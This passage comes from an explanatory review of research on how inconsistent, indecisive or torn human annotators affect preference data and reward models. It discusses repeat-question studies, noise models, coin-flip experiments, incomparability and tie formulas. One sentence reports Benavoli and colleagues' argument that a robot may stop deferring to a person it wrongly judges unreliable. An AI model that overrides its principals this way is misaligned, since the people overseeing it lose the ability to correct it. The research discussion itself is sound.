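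Could a minority of torn people account for all the reversals? If 29 per cent of participants were torn in this way on every dilemma and everyone else was settled, the average reversal rate would also be 14 per cent. But then 72 per cent of participants would never have reversed a rating, and the actual figure was 46 per cent. The results are much closer to what we would see if everyone had the same 14 per cent chance of reversing on each dilemma:

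| Number of dilemmas reversed | Actual share of participants | Expected if everyone had the same 14% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 40% |
| One | 33% | 40% |
| Two or more | 21% | 20% |

Most people seem to waver occasionally, different people on different cases, so removing a few unreliable participants would not get rid of the inconsistency.

### When the whole pattern of choices shifts

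Repeating a question shows whether a person's answer to it has changed. A person might also change how much weight they give to factors such as dependents or time on the waiting list, which would affect all their answers. To check for this, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each participant's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients.

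In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80 per cent of pairs, only slightly more than the 73 per cent for models of two different people. Sixty answers are too few to determine anyone's approach exactly, so the researchers also simulated people who followed a fixed rule without error. Models from different sessions with the same simulated person agreed on 89 per cent of pairs.

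Boerstler and colleagues take the shortfall from 89 to 80 as evidence that participants changed how they made decisions. That is possible, but the simulated people never made mistakes. A participant with constant weights and some random error would also produce slightly different models in different sessions. A fairer benchmark would have added noise to the simulated answers to match the inconsistency in participants' answers to repeated comparisons.

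In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues looked for different kinds of change in their larger sample. They split participants at the median twice, by how steady their answers were and by how steady their fitted models were. Of the 404 participants, 147 were steady on both measures and 153 were unsteady on both. People with steady answers relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on and gave more weight to the fact that mattered most to them. People who were unsteady on both measures drew on many facts throughout and kept changing how much weight they gave each one.

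The researchers can't tell from the choices alone whether the first group was getting tired or working out what it really thought. A system should learn from people's early answers if they were tired, since they still considered everything at that point, but from the later ones if they were forming a clearer view. The researchers therefore suggest asking people for their reasons as well.

Unsteady people are also harder to predict. When models were trained on one person's answers with the Bradley–Terry method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for those who were steady on both. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a model that predicts a single answer to a question must sometimes be wrong about someone who gives two. But in three of the four sessions used for training, errors for the unsteady group also became more frequent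 as time passed after training. Random error at a constant rate would not cause that increase, so some of these people's preferences had probably changed.

### Four explanations for an inconsistent rating

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets that researchers use to align language models. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rate how harmful requests to a chatbot are, from 0 to 100. They compared pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 20 per cent of the pairs were inconsistent, compared with 36 per cent in PluriHarms.

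The PRISM figure is not very reliable. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompts were similar but the chatbot's replies were not identical, and a person can reasonably give different scores to different replies. An appendix that draws on a much larger pool puts the rate at 55 per cent, so the figure also depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the PRISM pairs down to 44 in which the same person had scored exactly the same reply from the same chatbot twice. They sorted these into four categories:

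| Category | Meaning | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers because the task requires it | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
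| Measurement artifact | The person misread the reply or misunderstood the task | A reply that merely repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, which may not have settled yet | A reply agreeing that no insurrection leader can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

The idea of a non-attitude goes back to Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political questions months apart. It plausibly explains the scores for "Hello". It is less helpful with moral questions, about which most people have something to say. Only 4 of the 44 cases involved contested values, and Ghafouri and colleagues classified three of them as constructed preferences and one as genuine. We therefore can't learn much from this sample about how people answer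 moral questions, which worry the researchers most.

The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement. When they thought nobody could plausibly have a preference about the content, they usually classified the inconsistency as a non-attitude. They report that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes. They acknowledge that content informed the classification, but still treat this strong association as support for their scheme, which overstates the evidence.

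The annotator comparing replies about a frail parent would be hard to classify. Suppose they score reply A at 85 after thinking about falls, and at 60 after thinking about the parent's dignity. Ghafouri and colleagues would probably call this a constructed preference, since there are two legitimate ways to judge the reply and the score depends on which comes to mind. But it could equally be a genuine preference that hasn't settled. Their one example of an unsettled genuine preference had scores of 63 and 85. They chose that label partly because neither score was extreme, although their coding rules count scores of 80 or more as extreme. A morally uncertain annotator who gives real credence to both views could be put in either category, and the suggested treatment would differ.

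PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the researchers compared seven pairs of similar requests. In the three pairs they judged to be asking for the same thing in different words, 17 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to another version of it. This seems to be a response to wording, although the average rating for the two reactor requests also differed by 15 points, so annotators as a group may have seen a difference in danger that the researchers didn't.

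### What filtering removes

If some answers contain no information about values, an obvious remedy is to drop the people who give them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest several ways to use annotators' consistency, such as excluding those below a threshold and weighting each annotator's contribution to the loss by a reliability score. They don't recommend discarding every inconsistent answer, and they leave open whether either method would produce better reward models.

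Some developers already filter out weak preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether users want a chatbot to draw on what it remembers about them. Ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days, and preferred the same reply 68 per cent of the time. The rate was 74 per cent where they had first called one reply much better, and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better. With so few repeated comparisons, that difference could easily be chance. The developers then kept only the strong preferences, which left 291 of the 821 comparisons.

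That may be a sensible way to learn about chatbot memory, but filtering answers to moral questions can make annotators look more decided than they are. Suppose many annotators are torn about the frail parent, and each picks A with probability 0.6 whenever asked. We ask everyone twice and keep only those who give the same answer both times. On average, 36 per cent will choose A twice, 16 per cent will choose B twice, and the other 48 per cent will drop out. Among those who remain, support for A is 69 per cent instead of 60, and the score gap that the Bradley–Terry formula infers doubles from 0.41 to 0.81, even though these annotators are exactly as torn as the ones we removed.

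Filtering out inconsistent annotators can also reverse a majority. Suppose 30 annotators out of 100 are certain that autonomy should take priority and always choose B, while the other 70 are torn and choose A eight times in ten. A wins with 56 per cent of all answers. If we question everyone repeatedly and remove anyone who wavers, only the 30 remain and B wins unanimously. The result may still flip if we keep the torn annotators but give them less weight. Two answers from the same torn annotator would match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and if we use that as their weight, A's share falls to 49 per cent.

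These examples assume that people who change their answers are morally torn, which the repeat-question studies don't establish. But some evidence suggests that filtering out inconsistent people would favour those with simpler views. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues found that participants who considered more facts about the patients changed their answers more often. Someone who also weighs dependents and waiting time is therefore more likely to fail a consistency test than someone who always gives the kidney to whoever would live longest.

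Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing high-inconsistency annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases. Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. Random error alone shouldn't push ratings in one direction, so they conclude that ordinary averaging gives too much influence to unstable and permissive judgements.

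However, "inconsistency" in this analysis doesn't mean giving different answers to the same question. The researchers grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

A low ratio means that someone rates all the requests in a theme alike. An annotator who gives every privacy request 80 and every financial request 20 has a ratio of zero. Suppose a second annotator gives mild requests 20 and serious ones 80 in both themes. Their ratings vary about as much within a theme as they do overall, so their ratio is close to 1, even if they would repeat every rating exactly a year later. The second annotator would count as less reliable on this measure, although they may be paying more attention to each request.

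The 18.6 per cent figure therefore shows that the choice of annotators matters a great deal, but not that the people removed had no real preferences. The size of the effect is also unclear, because Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how this figure relates to the simulations in their appendix. In those simulations, which used panels of five annotators, the majority changed for 17 requests when they used only the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half.

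Ghafouri and colleagues say that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a valid answer. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer very consistently, but the answers will measure something the designers didn't intend. Similarly, a person who never doubts an appalling moral view will give the same answer each time.

Even calling consistency "necessary" seems too strong when someone is morally torn. If they pick a view at random each time, in proportion to their credences, their changing answers reflect their state of mind more accurately than a fixed answer would. Ghafouri and colleagues come close to accepting this elsewhere. They write that choosing A in 75 per cent of contexts can be a weak but real preference, and that training on it is defensible.

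### Whether a better noise model would do

Many machine learning researchers would respond that none of this requires new categories. The Bradley–Terry model can have a separate β for every annotator, and more elaborate versions can allow for questions that everyone finds difficult. Given enough data, such a model would learn by itself which answers are reliable.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that these tools exist but don't think they are enough. They argue that the four kinds of answer need different treatment, which a single scale of noisiness can't provide. An answer about "Hello" contains no information about values however the question is worded, while an answer about the reactor may contain some if the wording is held fixed. A noise model would give both a low weight, although the first should be discarded and the second needs a better question. They also point out that inconsistent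 annotators were more permissive, whereas standard noise models treat errors as equally likely in either direction.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because it relies on the inconsistency ratio, which has the problems described above, and because a model could easily include a term for how strict each annotator is. The first reason is better, and it applies more strongly to moral uncertainty than to the cases Ghafouri and colleagues discuss. A low β would describe the torn annotator's behaviour on a given comparison quite well. But it would also make the system give their answers less weight, and its predictions could still be wrong when the stakes rise.

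Any noise model needs repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For a task with 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5 per cent adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch someone who clicks at random but too few to distinguish between annotators with similar consistency. With 20 repeats, an annotator whose true rate of self-agreement is 80 per cent could easily score anywhere from 62 to 98 per cent. The repeats are more useful for finding which questions people answer inconsistently, since many annotators can contribute to that estimate. Some of that inconsistency may come from forcing people to choose when they would rather not.

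### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

Inconsistency causes particular trouble for active learning, a family of methods that choose each question based on a person's earlier answers, to learn their values from as few questions as possible. An active learner looks for comparisons that the person might decide either way, like the emergency doctor's decisions about borderline patients. But people are least likely to repeat their answers on these comparisons.

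Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested how much such inconsistency matters using simulated people. Each simulated person had a weight for every feature of a patient and answered up to 50 comparisons between patients. The researchers compared two active methods with choosing questions at random. One method selects the pair closest to the line where its current model's choice switches from one patient to the other. The other, a Bayesian method, selects the question whose answer is expected to be most informative.

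In one set of simulations, each simulated person changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some began to rely on a single feature, some took more features into account, and some switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questioning within 10 or 20 questions. With ten features and a drastic change, both active methods did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse. Their early questions suited values that the person no longer held, and they kept using the old answers to choose new questions.

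Another set of simulations compared two kinds of noise. With response noise, the person works out the value of each option from fixed weights, and a random error then affects the choice. This is essentially the noisy optimizer. The Bayesian method beat random questioning even when the errors were large. With preference noise, the person draws a new set of weights for each comparison. Here the advantage of active learning mostly disappeared unless the weights varied only slightly.

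Preference noise is the closer match to an annotator who thinks about safety on one question and autonomy on the next. The match is inexact because the simulated weights varied smoothly around an average, whereas a torn person might jump between two distinct views. The simulations also involved no real people. Still, they give designers a practical reason to find out why someone is inconsistent before choosing how to question them. Carefully chosen questions can still save effort if the inconsistency comes from random error around settled values. If the person's moral outlook changes from one question to the next, randomly chosen questions may work just as well, and they don't concentrate the interview on the cases where the person's answers are least stable.

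## What people mean when they decline to choose

Some annotators may contradict themselves because they have to pick a side when they would rather not. The obvious remedy is to let them decline, for example by asking for a coin flip. Designers then have to decide how to interpret that request, and their decision can change which option wins.

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an imaginary vote among 16 people. When everyone has to choose, option X beats option Y 10 votes to 6. When people may decline, 4 choose X, 5 choose Y and 7 decline. If we assume those seven see no difference between the options and count each as half a vote for X and half for Y, Y wins 8.5 to 7.5. But if nobody switched sides, six of the seven voted for X when they had to choose, and the half-votes don't reflect that leaning.

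### Coin flips and forced votes

McElfresh and colleagues asked two groups the same 15 questions about which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. The first group, of 60 people, had to pick a patient. The second group, of 62 people, could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 30 per cent of their answers.

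On every question, the same patient got more votes in both groups. This majority patient's share of the votes depends on how we treat the coin flips:

| Group and method of counting | Majority patient's share |
|---|---|
| Had to choose | 83% |
| Could flip a coin, flips discarded | 89% |
| Could flip a coin, each flip counted as half a vote each way | 77% |

The first and third figures should match if people who flip a coin would otherwise choose at random, and the first and second should match if they would otherwise vote like everyone else. The researchers rejected both hypotheses (p < 0.01 for each). Their test treats votes as independent although each participant cast 15, so it somewhat overstates the precision.

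We can also estimate how the coin-flippers would have voted if they had been unable to flip. In the group that could flip, 62 per cent of all answers went to the majority patient. The figure was 21 percentage points higher in the group that could not. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the difference came from people who would have flipped a coin if they could. This implies that 71 per cent of them chose the majority patient, so they lean the same way as everyone else, but less strongly.

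On one question, 62 people could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. Of these, 35 flipped the coin, 22 chose the more popular patient and 5 chose the other. Among those who had to choose, the vote was 54 to 6. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the forced votes would give the two patients scores 2.2 apart, which normally indicates a strong preference, even though more than half of those who could leave the decision to chance did so. Forcing an answer can also produce votes that hardly anyone would cast freely. On another question, nobody who could flip a coin chose the less popular patient, but 9 of the 60 people who had to choose did.

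McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people sometimes flip a coin even when the options aren't equivalent. The experiment shows that opting for a coin flip isn't the same as choosing at random, but it leaves open that people flip when the options are close. Someone may think a difference between two patients is too small to decide who lives, yet act on it if they have to choose. The researchers' own example fits this reading. When two patients were alike except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, most people flipped a coin if they could. Those who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker. A system that learned from the forced answers would be harsher on drinkers than most of the people it learned from.

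### Five explanations as formulas

The researchers then turned several explanations of indecision into models. Each participant gives the patients values, u(A) and u(B), and has a threshold λ. Every possible answer (A, B or a coin flip) gets a score, and the probability of an answer is

exp(score of that answer) / sum of exp(score) over all three answers

This extends the Bradley–Terry formula to a third answer. The models differ in how they calculate the scores:

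| The person flips a coin when | Score for choosing A | Score for flipping a coin |
|---|---|---|
| the patients are close in value | u(A) − u(B) | λ |
| the patients are far apart in value | u(A) − u(B) | 2 × (size of the gap) − λ |
| both patients are poor candidates | u(A) | λ |
| both patients are strong candidates | u(A) − u(B) | larger of u(A) and u(B), minus λ |
| neither patient is better on every feature | A's smallest lead over B on any feature | λ |

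The score for choosing B uses the same formula as the score for choosing A, with A and B swapped. McElfresh and colleagues print two sets of formulas for strong candidates, and only the set in their appendix, shown here, gives the rule they describe, which is a reason for some caution about the results for that model.

In the first model with λ at 1, if the patients have equal values, the person flips a coin 58 per cent of the time and picks each patient 21 per cent of the time. If A's value is higher by 1, the person picks A 47 per cent of the time and flips a coin just as often. If it is higher by 3, the person picks A 88 per cent of the time and flips a coin in nearly all the remaining cases.

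Most of the other models come from psychology. Shoppers may refuse to choose when they don't like any of the products enough, and people often avoid choosing between two very attractive options because giving one up is painful. Tversky and Shafir found in 1992 that people have trouble deciding when each option is better in some way. The second model, which describes someone who becomes indecisive when one patient is clearly better, has no such backing, and the researchers included it for completeness.

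They also modelled what indecisive people do when flipping a coin isn't an option. With probability q, the person reconsiders until they favour one of the patients, and otherwise they pick at random. With a lead of 1 in the example above, someone who always reconsiders would choose A 88 per cent of the time, and someone who always picks at random would choose A 70 per cent of the time. The votes in the first study suggest that q is slightly over half. Under this model, some forced answers reflect real leanings and others are guesses, and you can't tell which from a single answer.

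### No explanation fits everyone

In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues asked 132 people to choose between patients in 40 random pairs, with the option of flipping a coin. Another 132 people answered without that option. The researchers dropped 26 people from the first group because they never flipped a coin. They fitted each model to 20 of a person's answers and checked how well it predicted the other 20. For comparison, they included a standard choice model, random answers and a small neural network.

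The table gives the number of people whose answers each model predicted best. It also gives the typical probability each model assigned to a person's actual answer, calculated from the published medians.

| Model | Best for, could flip (106 people) | Probability | Best for, had to choose (132 people) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close in value | 29 | 0.43 | 26 | 0.63 |
| Far apart in value | 11 | 0.41 | 31 | 0.63 |
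| Both poor | 8 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Both strong | 22 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Neither better on every feature | 0 | 0.39 | 2 | 0.56 |
| Standard choice model | 5 | 0.41 | 4 | 0.58 |
| Random answers | 1 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Neural network | 30 | 0.32 | 61 | 0.61 |

The researchers take this as evidence that people are indecisive for different reasons. That is plausible, but the differences in predictive success are small. With eight models and only 20 test answers per person, different models would predict best for different people by chance alone. The neural network was most often the best predictor in both groups, yet among people who could flip a coin it typically did worse than random guessing, because it had largely memorized its training answers.

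The results for people who had to choose are even harder to interpret. The first two models make opposite claims about when people are indecisive, but they predicted equally well. They may have beaten the standard model simply because they can describe more decisive people within the researchers' limits on the size of the values. They can do this because both count the gap between the patients twice, once in A's score and once in B's.

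When the researchers pooled the answers of 100 people who could flip a coin, the first model did about as well as mixtures of two models, and only the neural network did better. Closeness therefore seems a sensible default explanation for a group's coin flips, though a risky one for an individual's. The fitted values were more stable than the explanations, since people generally favoured patients who were younger, drank less and had more dependents, whichever model fitted best. A designer who wants only a rough ranking of patients might not need to know why people flip coins.

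All five models explain indecision by how good the options are. But a person may know which option is better and still not want to be the one who chooses it. In *Moral Dilemmas*, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe a soldier who has to leave injured civilians to die because stopping would break orders and endanger comrades. The soldier may be sure this is right and still find it heart-wrenching. In a kidney study, someone who feels this way might flip a coin to avoid responsibility for a death. McElfresh and colleagues mention earlier research on people's wish not to "play god", but do not model it. Other people may flip a coin because they think it is the fair way to decide.

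Some people think both options are wrong. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane point out that they can still think one is better, just as someone can prefer Annie to Beth while believing both are bad people. An annotator who declines to choose between two replies may be rejecting both, and a label that records a tie would not show this.

### Parity and the small-improvement test

Philosophers have another explanation, in which the person has made no mistake and may lack no information. Two options can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Ruth Chang argues that some of these options are "on a par", which she regards as a fourth way for two options to compare, alongside better, worse and equally good. Others think such options can't be compared at all. McElfresh and colleagues mention parity as the philosophical version of their first model, but it is a poor match,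 because options on a par needn't be so close that a slight improvement to one would settle the matter.

The small-improvement test is the usual way to check whether someone who declines to choose finds the options equally good. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, explains it with an example from Sartre. A student had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. Suppose he found neither option better, then learned that he would be slightly more useful as a soldier than he had thought. If the options had been equally good, this should make him prefer joining, so if he still has no preference, they weren't equally good.

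The same test would work with the frail parent. Suppose the annotator can't choose between reply A, which favors safety, and reply B, which favors the parent's wishes. We improve A slightly by adding the phone number of a local care adviser, and call the result A+. If the annotator prefers A+ to A but still can't choose between A+ and B, no set of scores can represent their preferences. A and B would need equal scores because the annotator prefers neither, but A+ would need to score higher than A and no higher than B.

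Incomparability is also different from being unsure which option is better. An uncertain annotator thinks there may be a right answer that they haven't found. Wang imagines a panel of ethics experts who are certain about everything, including that no single set of weights for the competing values is correct. They might still agree that two options are incomparable. A minority of philosophers hold instead that hard choices are hard only because we don't know which option is better.

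### Can behaviour reveal which it is?

According to Wang, choices alone can't clearly distinguish incomparability from equality or uncertainty. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday might prefer it, might find the cities incomparable and pick one arbitrarily, or might start out torn and form a preference by thinking it over. Wang concludes that a system trained on such choices can't reliably learn what people value.

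This is clearly true of a single choice, but the small-improvement test uses several. Suppose an annotator asks for a coin flip between A and B, and we then offer A+ against each of them:

| Why the annotator flipped a coin | A+ or A? | A+ or B? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are equally good | A+ | A+ |
| They are too close for the difference to matter | flips again | flips again |
| They are incomparable | A+ | flips again |
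| The annotator is unsure which is better, and won't pick without knowing | A+ | flips again |
| The annotator is unsure, and expected choiceworthiness is exactly balanced | A+ | A+ |

Behaviour can therefore separate incomparability from equality, and from differences too small to matter, even when people have to choose, so Wang's claim is too strong here. If A and B had equal scores, the Bradley–Terry formula would predict that A+ beats B exactly as often as it beats A. An annotator who picks A+ over A 95 times in 100, but A+ over B only 52 times, doesn't fit that prediction.

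The claim holds up better for uncertainty, since the third and fourth rows of the table are identical. As with Alice and Bob, we might check whether the annotator looks for more moral arguments. But Wang also argues that people choose between incomparable options by deliberating, and change what they care about as they do. Sartre's student could spend weeks thinking and talking to friends whether he is uncertain or finds the options incomparable.

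Another option is to ask people directly what they mean. Wang considers adding "incomparable" to the possible answers but doubts that most respondents could tell it from indifference or uncertainty. Trained experts would solve that problem, but a small group of them wouldn't represent the public. Wang gives no data on how well ordinary people can tell these answers apart, and Theisen's participants could at least tell uncertainty about values from uncertainty about facts.

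Some evidence supports Wang's doubt, however. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane review research on "sacred values", such as human life, which people describe as impossible to quantify or trade away. Research in the same area shows that people do compare them, and many judge, for instance, that one person's death is better than the deaths of enough others. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane suggest that people may mean that certain acts are always wrong, rather than that they can't rank them. An annotator could therefore call two replies "incomparable" and still be able to say which is worse.

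### When people have to choose anyway

Most preference data come from people who had no way to answer "incomparable". In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) work out what a learning system would infer from such a person's answers. They imagine someone who is fully rational but judges options by two standards, such as welfare and autonomy. This person always chooses an option that both standards favour. When the standards conflict and the person has to choose, they combine the two using a weight that varies slightly from one choice to the next.

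Benavoli and colleagues prove that the probability of choosing A is then approximately

P(A over B) = Φ(average gap / (τ × difference between the two gaps))

Here Φ uses the normal distribution to turn a number into a probability, so Φ(0) is 0.5. The average gap is A's lead when each standard has its usual weight, and τ measures how much the weight varies.

Suppose the annotator usually gives welfare a weight of 0.6 and τ is 0.1. If A leads by 10 on welfare and B leads by 10 on autonomy, A's average lead is 2 and the two gaps differ by 20. The formula gives Φ(1), so the annotator chooses A 84 per cent of the time. If A instead leads by 2 on both standards, its average lead is still 2, but the annotator always chooses A.

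The annotator has applied the same two standards throughout, and their answers to the first pair vary only because the question made them settle a conflict they would have left open. A system that assumes random error around a single score would conclude that they were careless about that pair. Raising the stakes doesn't make them more consistent. If both gaps grow tenfold, the average lead and the difference between the gaps also grow tenfold, so the annotator still chooses A 84 per cent of the time. An annotator who consults one moral view at random would show the same pattern.

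The proof assumes one way of settling conflicts and requires the weight to vary only slightly. Benavoli and colleagues cite other mechanisms with a similar effect. They use the result to argue that a robot may stop deferring to a rational person it has mistaken for an unreliable one. They also call current alignment methods "flawed from the start" because annotators can't report incomparability.

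That verdict is stronger than the proof supports. The formula shows that the apparent errors are concentrated where the person's standards conflict. A system that accounted for this could learn something about the conflict even from forced choices. It would need many more answers than a system the person could tell about the conflict directly, and the usual single value of β would hide the pattern.

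### Learning from the answer "incomparable"

The Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent an answer of "incomparable". Christiano and colleagues discarded such answers. Newer methods are designed to learn from them by giving each option several scores, one for each thing the person cares about.

Benavoli and colleagues demonstrate a simple version with a simulated person who has two scores for every option. Given a pair, the person rejects an option only if it is worse on both scores, and otherwise keeps both options. For example, an option scoring 9.47 and 3.05 is better on both scores than one scoring 7.25 and 1.79, so the person keeps only the first. When the same scores are compared with 9.1 and 8.88, each option is better on one score, so the person keeps both. After 100 choices among 60 options, the system had recovered the shape of both sets of scores. It couldn't recover the exact numbers,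 because any rescaling that preserves the order of the options leads to the same choices.

This rule is too broad because it counts every conflict between two standards as incomparability. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe someone on the way to meet a friend for coffee who sees a child collapse in the street. Stopping to help means breaking a promise, so each option is better by one standard, but nobody would call the choice hard. Wang makes the same objection to methods that only list the options no other option beats on every objective.

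The model in Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, avoids this problem by taking the size of the conflict into account. The annotator has four possible answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Each answer gets a score, and the scores become probabilities in the same way as in the coin-flip models:

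- **First is better:** half the sum of its leads on all objectives.
- **Second is better:** the same number with the sign reversed.
- **Equivalent:** a constant, α.
- **Incomparable:** γ × √(number of objectives) × (standard deviation of the leads) + β.

The standard deviation is large when the objectives disagree, and γ sets how much that matters. In this model, β is a constant for the person's general tendency to answer "incomparable", and not the rationality coefficient. With two objectives, γ and α at 0.5 and β at 0, the model predicts these answers:

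| A's leads on welfare and autonomy | A better | B better | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 88% | 0.2% | 7% | 4% |
| 0 and 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| 3 and −3 | 8% | 8% | 14% | 70% |

A Bradley–Terry model that used only the sum of the leads would treat the last two rows as the same case, since the sum is zero in both. With γ at 0.5 and large leads, "incomparable" becomes the most likely answer only if the smaller lead is more than about 17 per cent of the larger one. In a lopsided conflict, such as the child in the street against the coffee, the child is easily the most likely choice.

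Drago and colleagues also prove limits on what a system can learn from such answers. With unlimited data, it can learn the sum of an option's scores up to a constant, but the size of the conflict only up to an unknown scale. With two objectives, it can't tell which is which, so someone would have to label one of them "welfare" afterwards. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives fit the same answers. They also show that training is harder, because for any model of this kind that behaves sensibly in extreme cases, the loss function has a shape that can trap ordinary training methods in a suboptimal solution. Apart from the mathematics, the evidence comes from a small simulated grid world, with no human annotators.

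Drago and colleagues' biggest assumption is that annotators who answer "incomparable" always do so because objectives conflict, though they acknowledge that the question may be ambiguous or that annotators may lack information. The most similar model that McElfresh and colleagues tested assumes that people flip a coin unless one patient is better on every feature. It was the best model for none of the 106 people who could flip. That model ignores how lopsided a conflict is, so its failure doesn't rule out Drago and colleagues' model, which still needs to be tested on real coin flips.

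Wang sketches a different approach, in which a system contains several reward models that weight the same objectives slightly differently. The system prefers an option if it scores highest under every model, and otherwise treats the choice as hard. Suppose the weight on welfare ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and autonomy gets the rest. Reply A scores 10 on welfare and 0 on autonomy, while reply B scores 0 on welfare and 10 on autonomy. A wins when the weight on welfare is 0.6, but B wins when it is 0.4. Raising A's welfare score to 11 doesn't change either result, so the system passes the small-improvement test. A wins under every weighting only if its welfare score is above 15.

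Nobody has tested this proposal on real choices, and it requires someone to decide which weightings are reasonable. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 could describe an annotator who thinks all these weightings are acceptable, or one who thinks a single weighting is correct but doesn't know which. The system would flag the same choices as hard for both, although only the second annotator lacks an answer that someone else might be able to supply.

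## Training on ties and stated confidence

An annotator who can't choose between the two replies about the frail parent can often say so only by pressing a button marked "tie". The designer can then discard the answer, count it as half a vote for each reply, or use a formula that treats a tie as a third possible answer with its own probability. This choice changes the scores the replies receive.

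### Two formulas for a tie

Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) published well-known extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that cover ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) set out both in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. In each, d is reply A's score minus reply B's, and ν sets how common ties are.

Rao and Kupper imagined a judge whose senses are not sharp enough to detect small differences. The judge perceives the true gap plus some random error, and declares a tie if the result is smaller than a threshold, ln ν. This gives

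P(A over B) = 1/(1 + ν × exp(−d))

P(B over A) = 1/(1 + ν × exp(d))

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) × P(A over B) × P(B over A)

Davidson wanted ties to leave the odds between the two clear answers alone, so that A still beats B exp(d) times as often as B beats A. The formula is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−d) + 2ν × exp(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2ν × exp(−d/2) × P(A over B)

Chen and colleagues set ν at 3 for Rao–Kupper and 1 for Davidson, which makes equally good options tie half the time. With those settings and a gap of 1, the formulas predict:

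| Formula | A | Tie | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 73.1% | – | 26.9% |
| Rao–Kupper | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% |
| Davidson | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% |

At a gap of 3, ties fall to 11 per cent under Rao–Kupper but only to 30 per cent under Davidson.

Both formulas make a tie most likely when the scores are equal, so using either one means assuming that people decline to choose because the options are close. McElfresh and colleagues tested a model in which people decline to choose when the patients' scores are close. It is Davidson's formula in another notation, with each gap counted double, and it was the best predictor for only a minority of the people who had the option of flipping a coin.

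To train a reward model with either formula, the designer applies the usual loss to all three answers. A tie pulls the two scores together, while a clear answer pushes them apart more strongly than it would under Bradley–Terry, because the annotator could have declared a tie and didn't. If A already leads by 1, the gradient from another vote for A widens the gap with a strength of 0.52 under Rao–Kupper, compared with 0.27 under Bradley–Terry.

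### One set of answers, three score gaps

We can try these methods on the coin flips that McElfresh and colleagues collected in their first kidney study. Of all the answers from people who could flip a coin, 62 per cent went to the majority patient, 30 per cent were flips and 8 per cent went to the other patient. If we treat these answers, crudely, as though they all concerned one pair of patients, we get:

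| Treatment of the coin flips | Score gap | Predicted majority if everyone had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 2.05 | 89% |
| Half a vote each way | 1.21 | 77% |
| Rao–Kupper, with ν fitted | 1.47 | 81% |
| Davidson, with ν fitted | 2.05 | 89% |

Among the people who had to choose, the majority was 83 per cent, which is closest to the Rao–Kupper prediction. Under the Rao–Kupper model, someone below the threshold still perceives a slight difference and can act on it if necessary, whereas counting ties as half-votes treats that person as having no leaning. For a single pair, Davidson's formula gives the same gap as discarding the coin flips; ties affect its scores only when many pairs share one value of ν. The 83 per cent result is weak support for Rao–Kupper, because some of the 15 questions produced far more coin flips than others and pooling hides that.

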